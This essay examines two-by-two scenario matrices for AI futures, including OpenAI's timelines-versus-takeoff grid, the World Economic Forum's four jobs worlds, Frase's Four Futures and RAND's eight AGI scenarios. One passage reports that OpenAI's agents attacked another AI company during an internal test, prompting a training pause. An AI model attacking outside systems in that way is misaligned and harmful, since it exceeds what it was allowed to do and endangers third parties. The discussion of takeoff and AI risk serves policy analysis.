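The fullest defence of this position is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post by two writers who did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the argument, but wanted to state it as well as its supporters could. The writers added "continuous" because a jump in capabilities is dangerous even if little changes in the years before and after it. Developers hope to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and that works better when the generations are close in capability.

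The post concedes that long timelines with a slow takeoff look safer than short timelines with a slow takeoff, since the takeoff is just as gradual and there is more time to prepare beforehand. Its argument therefore has to be that a slow takeoff is *more likely* if timelines are short.

Two mechanisms might produce that link. The first is coordination, which would let developers slow down together when systems became dangerous. When the post appeared, the few leading developers were all Western, and most accepted that AI could be very dangerous. Training also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Ten years later there might be more developers in more countries, some of them less cautious. The second mechanism is overhang. If AGI came late, better and cheaper chips could have piled up by then, and the first developer to find the right methods could scale them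 up very suddenly. A long moratorium on large training runs would have the same effect, because chips would keep improving while it lasted.

Hurrying still shortens the time before takeoff, so the argument also depends on a year during takeoff being worth more than a year before it. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments tend to regulate what they can already see. As a made-up example, suppose hurrying brings AGI forward by four years and stretches the takeoff from one year to three. Hurrying then helps only if the two extra years of takeoff are worth more than the four years lost before it.

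The post adds that this path could be extremely dangerous even if it is the safest available. Whether anyone can follow it safely depends on how hard alignment is, which the two writers said was the part of the case they understood least.

### Putting numbers on the link

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the link between the axes matters. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from AI in each cell is as follows:

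| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 10% | 40% |
| Long timelines | 5% | 30% |

Anyone who looked only at the grid would choose long timelines, because they are safer in both columns. The safest cell is long-slow, at 5%.

Now suppose that the probability of a slow takeoff is 0.8 if timelines are short and 0.4 if they are long. With short timelines, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. With long timelines, it is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. Short timelines are the safer choice, even though they are worse in each column, because they make a slow takeoff much more likely.

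If the probability of a slow takeoff is 0.6 under both short and long timelines, the answer reverses. The risk is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22% with short timelines and 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15% with long ones. The risks in the cells are the same as before. Only the probabilities of a slow takeoff given each timeline have changed, and the grid does not show them.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of a slow takeoff if timelines are short, and *q* the chance if they are long. The risk is 40 − 30*p* per cent for short timelines and 30 − 25*q* per cent for long ones, so short timelines are safer only if *p* is greater than 1/3 + 5*q*/6. If *q* is 0.4, *p* has to be above about 0.67, and if *q* is 0.6, above about 0.83. Once *q* reaches 0.8, no value of *p* is high enough. On these risk figures, someone who thinks a slow takeoff is very likely whether timelines are short or long has little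 reason to hurry.

Easier coordination might lower the risk in the short-slow cell below 10%, but with these numbers that alone would not make short timelines safer than long ones. If the chance of a slow takeoff is 0.6 on either timeline, even a short-slow risk of zero would leave the total risk at 16% for short timelines, against 15% for long ones, because the short-fast risk remains. To change the result, coordination would have to make a slow takeoff more likely or a fast one less deadly.

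### Whether anyone can choose a slow takeoff

The calculation treats timelines as something a person can choose. As the previous section explained, that is partly true for a leading AI company. This makes OpenAI's matrix odd, because one axis is partly the company's own decision and the other is an uncertainty it would like to influence.

Critics object that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. If AI systems can improve themselves very quickly once they pass some threshold, a developer that hurries towards it only gets there sooner. The reply is that the argument needs hurrying only to change the odds of a fast takeoff, even if nobody can choose the speed directly, and that a company clearly has more control over when it trains its next model than over what happens after AGI.

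This reply is fair, but it holds only if hurrying itself changes the odds. Short timelines and slow takeoffs might go together for another reason. If progress is naturally gradual, useful AI tools appear early, speed up research and bring AGI forward. Slow takeoffs would then occur mostly in worlds with short timelines, and the probabilities could well be 0.8 and 0.4, but rushing would not make a slow takeoff more likely, because the gradual technology produced both. For the calculation to guide a decision, *p* and *q* have to be the chances of a slow takeoff if developers deliberately hurried or held back, and nobody has good estimates of those.

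### The dispute about spare computing power

Very short timelines might bring a large overhang too. In 2023 developers could still have spent far more on computing power than they did, so if AGI had arrived then, they could have scaled it up quickly just by spending more. Defenders of the overhang claim can answer that data centres take time to build, whereas existing chips can be put to a new use at once. The argument therefore depends on how fast the industry can build, and on whether AGI needs a sudden new insight or only steady scaling. Long timelines are worse if it needs a sudden insight, because the chips to scale it up would already exist when the insight came.

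Altman's later efforts to raise money for chip manufacturing seem hard to reconcile with a concern about spare computing power, since making more chips could add to it. The best defence is probably that chips aren't spare if developers use them as soon as they arrive, but those chips still bring AGI closer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has rare data on what happens to computing power when a developer restricts the use of a model. In August 2026 the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and required staff to run it only in more secure environments. The following week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed.

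These figures cover one week at one company, and only reinforcement learning, a type of training. Still, they suggest that chips won't necessarily sit unused during a pause, because researchers found other work for them almost immediately. Restricting one kind of model may therefore not slow AI research as a whole. The worry about overhang also remains, because the company could move the same chips back as soon as it lifted the restriction.

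### Promises to slow down later

The coordination half of the argument is weaker because a company that hurries now is asking others to trust that it will slow down when it matters. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander's reply to the 2023 statement, opens with an imagined ExxonMobil statement on climate change, in which the company promises to do everything environmentalists want in the future, once climate change starts to be a real threat.

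Hurrying may also damage the coordination it is supposed to exploit. If a popular product draws rivals and investors into the field, timelines get shorter and the race gets harder to stop, so the world gets short timelines without easy coordination. Many critics thought ChatGPT had done this. The argument for short timelines also supports what an AI company would want to do anyway. This doesn't make it wrong, but it is a good reason to demand better evidence than a plausible story for the link between short timelines and easy coordination.

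### What OpenAI's leaders have said about takeoff since 2025

At the start of 2025, Altman still seemed to expect something like the short-slow cell. TIME quoted his prediction from the previous month that AGI would be followed by "a long continuation" before superintelligence, with the world going on mostly the same way. That June, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be.

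By February 2026, Altman had said at an event that it would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and that this was stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. In July he told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. He still expected the result to be hugely positive.

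OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), was more worried. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could be sustained into *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He expected capability to jump at least as much in the next few years as it had in the past three years. On the day his essay came out, OpenAI also released figures on research, which put the work of its AI agents at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

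These statements don't disprove the claim that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. A fast takeoff would have a probability of 0.4 if the chance of a slow one was 0.6, and 0.2 if it was 0.8, so seeing a fast takeoff would be only modest evidence against OpenAI's view. A takeoff that is "faster than I originally thought" may also still be slow by someone else's definition. And the claim is hard to test because nobody will see how the takeoff would have gone if AGI had come late.

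The promise of coordination is easier to check, since developers can now either slow down or not. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. He also thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular, because the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. A few days later, Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

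Some AI developers have already slowed down. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though its chief executive had previously called for 60. These are decisions by single companies and last for weeks, while the 2023 argument depends on developers slowing down together for long enough to change the shape of the whole takeoff.

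On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. If governments or companies enforced such limits, takeoff speed would depend partly on their policies, and their planners could no longer treat it as an outside uncertainty.

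The timelines axis has changed too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes many people re-evaluating their timelines that November, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports many sceptics. A group that agreed with Patel would have to treat short timelines as a predetermined element, which would remove the bottom row of OpenAI's matrix and leave two scenarios. It could instead move the poles closer together, say to two years and ten, or choose a different second axis.

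### Grid or frames

How much a link between the axes matters depends on how planners interpret the finished matrix. Ramirez and Wilkinson name two interpretations in their subtitle, "Grid or frames?". In the manuscript version, *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, they describe the method's simplicity as attractive but only apparent. They want planners to choose openly between the two interpretations, since each has advantages and drawbacks.

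A *grid* is a kind of map. The axes are dimensions, the poles are their ends, and each cell is a region where the future might fall. A planner can mark where the world is today and track its movement, ask what lies between two cells, or compare the same option in all four. The risk calculation above relies on reading OpenAI's matrix as a grid, and Altman read it the same way when he called one quadrant the safest. For a matrix used this way, the poles need clear definitions, an empty cell is a mistake, and a strong link between the axes distorts every conclusion drawn from it.

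A *frame* is a way of looking at a situation that determines which facts seem important. On this reading, the two axes are mainly a tool for reaching four different points of view, and the group can set them aside once it has started developing the stories. The stories can then include causes that appear on neither axis. As long as each story makes sense and leads its readers to see their situation differently, the stories don't have to be equally likely or together cover every possibility, and the axes don't have to be independent.

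Ramírez's other work fits this second reading well. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, by Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, argues that companies should use several plausible scenarios to reframe their long-term strategies rather than to predict the future. OECD (2024), presenting his approach to public policy, describes "strategic reframing" as immersing people in future scenarios that challenge their deepest assumptions. It also says planners must explicitly define the scenarios' user and purpose.

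OpenAI's four cells look quite different as frames. In the short-slow world, safety is a practical job that engineers do with the help of the latest models. In the short-fast world, it is more like an emergency, and depends on the precautions already in place. If timelines are long and takeoff is slow, laws and institutions have time to provide much of the protection. If timelines are long and takeoff is fast, decades of theory have to be right the first time, because there will be little chance to experiment. A lab could learn from each frame by asking which of its current plans would look foolish there. It couldn't call one of them "the safest quadrant", because the world can't be steered into a frame.

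Frames are more forgiving, which is also their main drawback, because a group can always defend a weak story as a fresh perspective. A grid at least gives critics something definite to attack. Planners also shouldn't switch from one reading to the other partway through. If a team writes its four stories as frames, without checking whether the axes are linked, it shouldn't later count the cells in which a policy succeeds. Success in three cells out of four sounds robust, but with the strong link in the first table, the one failure could be in a world with a 40% chance of happening.

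## Turning four cells into four stories

A pair of poles gives too little detail to test a decision. A labour ministry testing a policy against "Fast AI progress, unprepared workers" would also need to know who has lost a job, which employers are still hiring, and what the government can afford to do about it. Planners add that detail in stages 7 and 8 of the standard method.

### From end state to storyline

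In stage 7 the group describes each of the four worlds as it stands in the final year. Using the same headings for all four, such as employment, wages and public finances, lets a reader compare them line by line. The group has not yet explained how any of these worlds came about.

The explanation comes in stage 8. According to Wright and Goodwin's *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, a finished scenario contains a description of the end state, an interpretation of current events and their later effects, and a consistent account of how the world got from the present to that end state. All four stories start from the same present.

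One way to write the account is to work backward from the end state, asking at each step what must have happened just before it. Suppose the ministry's end state for 2035 has half as many junior office jobs as today. Employers must have stopped filling those jobs by about 2032. To do that, they must have trusted AI systems with unsupervised work by about 2030, and somebody must already have settled who pays for the systems' mistakes. The group can check each step. If nobody can explain why insurers would have agreed to cover such work by 2029, the end state needs a later date or a different route.

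Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, built its scenarios in a similar way in February 2025. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe the process in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. The company's strategy team handed out cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces workers widely. Each group then mapped a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. Unum's strategy only ran to 2030, but the later date encouraged people to think more broadly. When two maps overlapped or ended in the same place, participants merged them.

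A storyline also has to cover who does what, and why. Wack's team worked out its oil scenarios by asking what each producing country would want. Wright and Goodwin generalize this approach, arguing that human motives are one of the few near-certainties about the future. For example, if international air travel ended for some unknown reason, managers would still want to meet colleagues abroad, so video conferencing would grow.

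Wright and colleagues recommend role-play to find out how people might react. Outsiders play the people and organisations in a story, say how they would respond to an event, hear the other responses, and respond again until they run out of ideas. In a jobs scenario, for example, somebody playing a trade union would fight the loss of half the junior posts, a reaction that a writer working alone could easily forget. Wright and colleagues also have each of the four sub-groups criticise the other three stories, or propose different developments for them, before anyone writes a final version.

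Each world then gets a name so that people can refer to it in a meeting without repeating the plot. Shell's "three miracles" was a very good name because managers could see straight away what they would have to believe.

Finally, the group chooses *signposts*, early signs that one of the worlds is emerging. A good signpost is much more likely in one world than in the others. Suppose the four worlds are equally likely, and a sign has a 60% chance of appearing in one and a 20% chance in each of the others. Seeing it raises the probability of that world from 25% to 50%. If the sign had a 60% chance in all four, seeing it would change nothing, however dramatic it was. A signpost should also appear early enough to act on. In the ministry's story, the first insurance policy for unsupervised AI work would come years before the job losses.

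### The World Economic Forum's four worlds

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* is a full example of what these two stages produce. The Forum published it in January 2026, after workshops and consultations with chief strategy officers and other experts, to help businesses plan for AI's effects on jobs by 2030. One axis is *AI advancement*, the pace and scale of progress in AI's abilities and autonomy. The other is *workforce readiness*, the availability of skills that prepare workers for an AI-driven economy.

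| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI advancement | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The poles of the first axis are loosely worded. Mathematically, anything that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, even if the percentage is tiny. The Forum clearly means something like "very fast" and "gradual", but it sets no threshold between them. The second axis has the same problem as the labour ministry's "readiness of workers", because the businesses reading the paper partly decide how much training their staff get.

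Both incremental worlds follow a fall in the value of AI companies in the mid-2020s. In the Co-Pilot Economy, AI skills become as common as basic digital skills were at the start of the decade, and most people work alongside AI tools that take over their routine tasks. In Stalled Progress, breakthroughs are rare and costly, employers automate jobs they can't fill, and skilled trades become more valuable. Early-career jobs are among the most exposed in this scenario.

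### Two worlds from poles to narrative

Supercharged Progress combines exponential AI with widespread readiness. In the World Economic Forum's narrative, radically redesigned education and training have let workers adapt quickly. Competition from open-source models, which anyone can download and build on, has sped up the development of AI agents and kept them cheap. Many occupations have vanished by 2030, and some workers now oversee hundreds of "digital employees". Global economic growth is close to double digits. Regulation and social safety nets lag behind, though some governments are trying out universal basic income.

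In the Age of Displacement, AI advances exponentially but education changes little. Businesses can't find people with the right skills, so they automate instead, which costs far less than retraining. The share of work tasks performed by technology rises from 22% in the mid-2020s to more than 50% by 2030, when it is approaching 90% in the most exposed sectors. Displaced workers crowd into gig work and jobs that depend on human contact, which can't absorb them all. Tax revenue shrinks just as governments have to pay for mass unemployment.

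Only part of this follows from the poles. If AI improves very fast, machines will probably take over more tasks and productivity will probably rise. If workers also have the right skills, more of them should find new roles. Education reform, or its absence, is at least a natural explanation for why workers are or aren't ready, but the Forum added the rest.

Open-source competition is the most important addition because it appears in only one of the two narratives. Competing models also spread in the Age of Displacement, but a handful of "state-like" companies control the leading models, the computing power and the data. The two worlds therefore differ in the structure of the AI industry as well as in readiness. A company that compared them to estimate the value of training would credit training with benefits that partly come from cheap open models. The Forum could have avoided this by giving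 both worlds the same industry structure, or by explaining how an unprepared workforce leads to concentration. For example, firms without skilled staff might have to buy finished products from a few large suppliers, but the narrative includes no such link.

The weak safety nets are an assumption about policy, because fast AI progress doesn't prevent a government from expanding unemployment benefits in time. Weak safety nets may be a reasonable guess for a company to plan around, but a finance ministry decides such benefits itself.

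Growth of nearly 10% is the boldest addition. The Forum puts recent labour productivity growth at 1.5% a year and cites an early projection that AI could add 1.3 percentage points, for a total of 2.8%. To reach nearly 10%, productivity would have to grow several times faster than that, because employment is unlikely to rise quickly while whole occupations disappear. Very capable AI might make this possible, but a reader can't infer that figure, rather than 4% or 20%, from "exponential advancement".

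Both narratives are much stronger on stage 7 than on stage 8. The Forum describes every world under the same five headings (occupations and tasks, economic outlook, value chains, inequality, and policy), which makes them easy to compare. But it gives few dated events and seldom explains who acted or why. In the education reform, for example, a student who began a redesigned three-year degree in the autumn of 2027 would graduate in 2030, so universities could hardly have prepared most of the workforce by then. Employers would have to do most of the retraining, and the Forum would need to trace events back to 2026 to explain why they paid for it when they could have automated.

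The names can also mislead. In Supercharged Progress, wages plummet across most sectors and displacement is common everywhere, but someone who saw only the grid would take it for the best of the four outcomes.

### The indicators

The World Economic Forum also lists eight indicators, with a recent baseline for each and arrows showing the direction it might take in each world. The table gives the baselines and summarizes what happens in the two narratives. MMMU is a test with questions that combine text and images, and *agentic AI* means systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

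| Indicator | Baseline | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability (average MMMU score of the top five models) | 84.2 | Advances exponentially | Advances exponentially |
| AI literacy and related skills | No measure exists | Widespread | Limited |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.5% a year | Soars | Surges |
| Unemployment | 5% | Well-prepared countries avoid mass unemployment | Mass unemployment |
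| Consumer confidence index | 48.8 | Not described | Below 44, the previous low |
| Businesses scaling up agentic AI | 23% | Broad use | Pervasive use |
| Hourly earnings of the top 10% relative to the bottom 10% | 16.8 | Inequality widens | Inequality reaches a historic level |
| Operating margin of S&P 500 companies | 12.6% | Rises significantly | Rises, thanks to a few companies |

The Forum notes that the arrows are illustrative and meant only for building scenarios. It derived them from the narratives and from extrapolations of similar research, so they aren't independent evidence that the narratives are right. They also show direction but not size, so an upward arrow for unemployment could mean 6% or 25%.

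Some indicators distinguish the four worlds better than others. Profit margins rise in three of them, so a rise would mainly be evidence against Stalled Progress. Consumer confidence is more useful because it falls in both worlds with limited readiness and strengthens in the Co-Pilot Economy. The two axes are the hardest to track. Workforce readiness has no standard global measure. AI capability has one, the MMMU score, but it had already reached 84.2 out of a maximum of 100 before the paper came out, which leaves little room to tell exponential progress from incremental.

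Other tests give a clearer picture of capability. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on a very hard set of questions from many disciplines. By November 2026 a model had reached 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, though that model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The same month, a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. This is hard to fit into a world where breakthroughs are rare. On the first axis, the evidence of late 2026 points to the exponential pole.

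The Forum has no indicator for youth employment, even though this is where researchers have looked hardest for early effects of AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount hasn't discernibly dropped. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

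So far, AI resembles that of the top row, while the job market, if anything, resembles Stalled Progress, where early-career jobs suffer first. In the Age of Displacement, routes into work narrow at all skill levels. This mixture doesn't refute the matrix, because 2030 is years away and employers may be slow to respond to new systems. It does suggest that hiring of experienced workers in exposed occupations is a better signpost than the overall unemployment rate. If that hiring began to fall too, it would be a strong sign of the Age of Displacement, and the fall would probably show up well before unemployment reached a historic level.

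### Why detailed stories seem too likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every part of the story has to come true. Yet a more detailed story often feels more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this *conjunction effect*, in which people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. According to Wright and Goodwin, imagining a sequence of events makes it seem more likely than the events' separate probabilities allow. The effect is stronger if each event appears to cause the next, as in a storyline from stage 8.

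Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. In this example, the cell for Supercharged Progress has a 25% chance, and within that cell, education reform on the necessary scale has a 60% chance. If the reform happens, open-source competition has a 60% chance of keeping agents cheap, and if both happen, growth has a 20% chance of getting close to double digits. The probability of the story is then 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 1.8%. The calculation already allows for one event making the next more likely. A dozen more details would bring the result close to zero, and Wright and Goodwin accept that any detailed scenario has only an infinitesimal chance of coming true.

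A story with a tiny probability can still be a good test of a decision, since the cell it belongs to still has a 25% probability. But managers may start to expect that particular story. Wright and Goodwin cite research suggesting that people who construct scenarios can become too confident in their ability to anticipate the future. They also report a worry that a story made from managers' existing beliefs will strengthen those beliefs, which would defeat one of the main purposes of the exercise.

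Having several stories with different causes helps, because it is harder to be sure of one when three others seem just as reasonable. Wright and Goodwin also recommend general wording. A scenario might refer to more efficient car engines rather than the invention of a hydrogen engine. Similarly, the Forum could have written that AI agents become cheap, which would cover open-source competition, a price war and better chips. General wording makes the story duller, though, and a dull story may not change anyone's mind. A sensible compromise is to keep the vivid details but mark which ones the scenario depends on.

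Scenario planners usually reply that they deal in plausible futures and leave probable ones to forecasters. An experiment by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises*, weakens this defence. In a simulated scenario exercise, three groups assigned extreme values to clusters of driving forces. One group was asked for "probable" values, one for "plausible" values and one for "surprising" values. The first two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and a follow-up showed that people understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. The group asked for surprising values gave more extreme ones.

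The experiment examined how people set outcomes and didn't measure how much they believe a finished story. Still, if participants hear "plausible" as "probable", a disclaimer that scenarios are only plausible probably does little to stop readers treating them as forecasts. The writers, at least, could easily remedy the problem when describing their end states by asking for a surprising unemployment rate in 2030 instead of a plausible one.

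### One cause after another

Stories also distort how change happens. Wright and Goodwin cite the writer Nassim Taleb's warning against treating events as a row of dominoes, each knocking over the next. Most events have several causes and several effects. The Age of Displacement reads much like a row of dominoes: skills are scarce, so firms automate, so workers lose their jobs, so consumers lose confidence, so societies become unstable. But consumers who fear for their jobs spend less, which should hurt the firms that automated, yet profit margins rise in this world. This could happen if a few AI companies earn enough to lift the average, but the story should explain who is still buying.

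Cairns and Wright (2018), in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development*, observe that workshop facilitators ask participants to draw arrows of influence between driving forces without ever defining "cause", so people use the arrows loosely. This affects the finished stories, which depend on the arrows. Cairns and Wright describe their approach as prediction *within* each scenario, where the causal logic determines how that future develops.

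The most thorough criticism comes from Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis of causation*. They argue that the standard method concentrates too much on the *efficient cause*, roughly the event or agent that sets a change going. They propose a step-by-step version of the method that includes Aristotle's broader account of causation, with its four causes, which Cole (2019) lists as material, formal, efficient and final.

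Suppose that in one scenario a large bank closes its graduate scheme in 2028. The efficient cause might be the release of an AI agent that can do the graduates' work. The material cause is what the change is made from, such as digital records and cheap computing power. The formal cause is how the bank arranges its work, including any rule that a person must sign off each loan. The final cause is the purpose, perhaps to cut costs or to keep up with a rival.

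A group that looks only for the efficient cause will base its story on one product launch. If the launch doesn't happen, managers may conclude that the danger has passed. A group that considers all four causes can see that the records, the computing power and the wish to cut costs would remain, and that another product could set off the same change. It can also see that a strict rule about human sign-off could save many of the jobs even after the agent arrived. The other causes are also better signposts, since a bank's records and rules are visible long before a launch.

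Planners can also check causal claims against history. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) recommends researching the major turning points in an organisation's past, what people expected at the time, and why they were wrong. It also recommends *counterfactual analysis*, or working out what the present would look like if the expected outcome had happened. The bank could compare what its managers expected from earlier waves of automation with what then happened to its staff. If the managers expected job losses that never came, the reason might also apply to AI agents.

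This adds a lot of work, and historians disagree about causes. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright see the disagreement as useful, because colleagues who explain a past change differently often expect different things from the next one. They also accept that some important events will have no precedent, so a group shouldn't rule out a development just because nothing like it has happened before.

### Drafting with generative AI

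Planners have started to use AI for part of the writing. Ramirez and colleagues describe how teams at Unum and at Fazer, a Finnish food company, had a language model draft narratives from their workshop results. They estimate that this cut the time to produce the narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These are rough figures from people involved in the work, since two of the four authors are managers at the companies. To check the drafts, Fazer discussed its scenario descriptions with outside experts, and Unum went back to the original documents behind the model's research. In one prompt, Fazer asked the model to make a description "more captivating", which can get people to read a scenario but can also make an unlikely story seem likely. In another, it asked for reasons why the same future might not be plausible. Teams would do well to use the two prompts together.

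## The matrices that have been drawn for advanced AI

A socialist magazine editor, researchers at RAND, a European think tank and an EU advisory body have also used two axes to describe futures with AI, as OpenAI did in its grid of timelines and takeoff and the World Economic Forum did in its four worlds for jobs. Some of their matrices make AGI an axis, some assume it will arrive and some leave it out, which affects what the rest of the matrix can be about.

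### Frase's four futures

Peter Frase, an editor at the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, described the oldest of these matrices in his essay "Four Futures" (2011), more than a decade before ChatGPT. He later turned it into a short book, *Four Futures* (2016), with a chapter for each world.

In *Four Futures*, Frase explored what might follow capitalism. He assumed that automation would continue until the economy no longer needed human labour. He then asked whether energy and raw materials would be plentiful enough to give everyone a high standard of living, and whether people would share the wealth as equals or an elite would control it.

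| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism | Rentism |
| Scarcity | Socialism | Exterminism |

Frase's model for communism is Star Trek, where a replicator makes any object on request and energy costs almost nothing. People would still compete for reputation, so he concedes that "egalitarian" isn't quite the right word. There would be many hierarchies, but a musician's fame wouldn't give her political influence.

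Rentism has the same replicators, but companies own the patterns, so people have to pay a licence fee to make even a cup of tea. People without jobs would have difficulty paying it. Frase thinks four kinds of work might survive: designing new things, marketing them, suing people who copy them, and guarding the property of the rich. He expects software and drones to take over much of this as well. A tax on profits could fund a guaranteed income so that customers could keep buying, but each company would be better off if only the others paid the tax.

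Frase described the other two worlds in Karlin's *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe*, an interview for the news site Truthout. Under socialism, machines can make anything, but the environment can't sustain unlimited production, so people have to plan consumption together. Under exterminism, the rich no longer need workers, and giving everyone else a decent life would lower their own standard of living. They retreat behind walls and drones and leave the rest to die, through neglect or worse.

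Rentism and exterminism both have an elite that owns the machines. In rentism goods are abundant, and the elite can make money by charging for access. In exterminism goods are scarce, and everyone else is a burden to the elite. Crossing the two axes shows that the same hierarchy is unfair under abundance and murderous under scarcity, which neither axis would show alone.

In most other ways, Frase's matrix isn't of the standard kind. He wrote it alone, with no workshop, date or signposts. He also chose a second axis that his readers are supposed to influence, which would be a mistake in a planning exercise, but his aim was political. He told Karlin that none of the four worlds is destiny, that all of them already exist in some ways, and that the question is what people will do together to get more of the ones they want.

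The four worlds are therefore more useful as ways of thinking about the future than as distinct outcomes. In *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, a Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung interview from about two years after the book, Frase called them simplified "ideal types", a term from the sociologist Max Weber. He thought the movement towards communism and eco-socialism had become more plausible in the United States, and that rentism and exterminism had become more real. If the same two years count as evidence for all four worlds, they don't show which one is coming.

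The same interview raises a problem for the starting assumption. Frase argued that high wages and strong unions push employers to automate, and that employers with plenty of cheap, docile workers may not bother. In that case, full automation is less likely in a hierarchical society, yet rentism and exterminism both need it. (AI that costs less than the worst-paid worker would remove the difficulty, but in 2011 Frase couldn't take that for granted.)

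### RAND's eight AGI futures

In July 2025 RAND published a larger grid about power between states, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes that AGI is possible and will be transformative. One axis is how centralised AGI development is, and the other is who gains power as a result. The second axis has four values because the experts interviewed for the paper disliked a simple choice between America winning and losing.

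| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and tested and revised them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. It chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, reasoning that even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify preparing for it. The scenarios have no target year.

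In the first scenario, companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies adopt it faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips, so the gap between the two sides widens. In Cold War 2, the United States and China end up with roughly equivalent AGI. This counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States started with a clear lead and lost it.

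One axis, centralisation, is at least partly a driving force, but the other, the geopolitical outcome, is a result. Pavel and colleagues intended the scenarios to show that centralisation is crucial in determining the outcome. The grid can't show this, because all four outcomes appear in both rows, whether one actor leads or many do. To support the claim, they would have needed to estimate how likely each outcome is in each row. They did acknowledge that the axes "are not fully independent", and that politics can affect centralisation as well as the other way round.

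An outcome axis also makes it hard to test a policy. A government can't ask how well export controls on chips would work in The New '90s, because the United States is already ahead in that story. It can work backwards and ask what would have to be true for the story to happen. RAND uses its scenarios this way, borrowing from *assumption-based planning*, a method it developed earlier in which planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and watch for signs that they are failing.

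The coalition scenario, for example, depends on the United States keeping its lead in research and talent, on AGI making enough money to sustain private investment, and on allies continuing to cooperate on chip controls. It also depends on being first, although a country that copies quickly might do just as well, and it assumes developers can make AGI reliable. These lists are more useful than the grid because an official can check most of the items now.

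Pavel and colleagues urge policymakers to start preparing but make no specific policy recommendations. They say they chose centralisation partly because American policy can influence it, for instance through export controls. By the standard rules, that makes it a poor axis for the US government, though a good one for a smaller country that has to adapt to US decisions.

Smaller countries might also have wanted different columns. The team considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its rivals all gain power over the rest of the world, but merged it with the first two because one side usually gains more. The fifth outcome could be the most important one for an Indian or Brazilian planner.

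### The Forum's geoeconomic matrix

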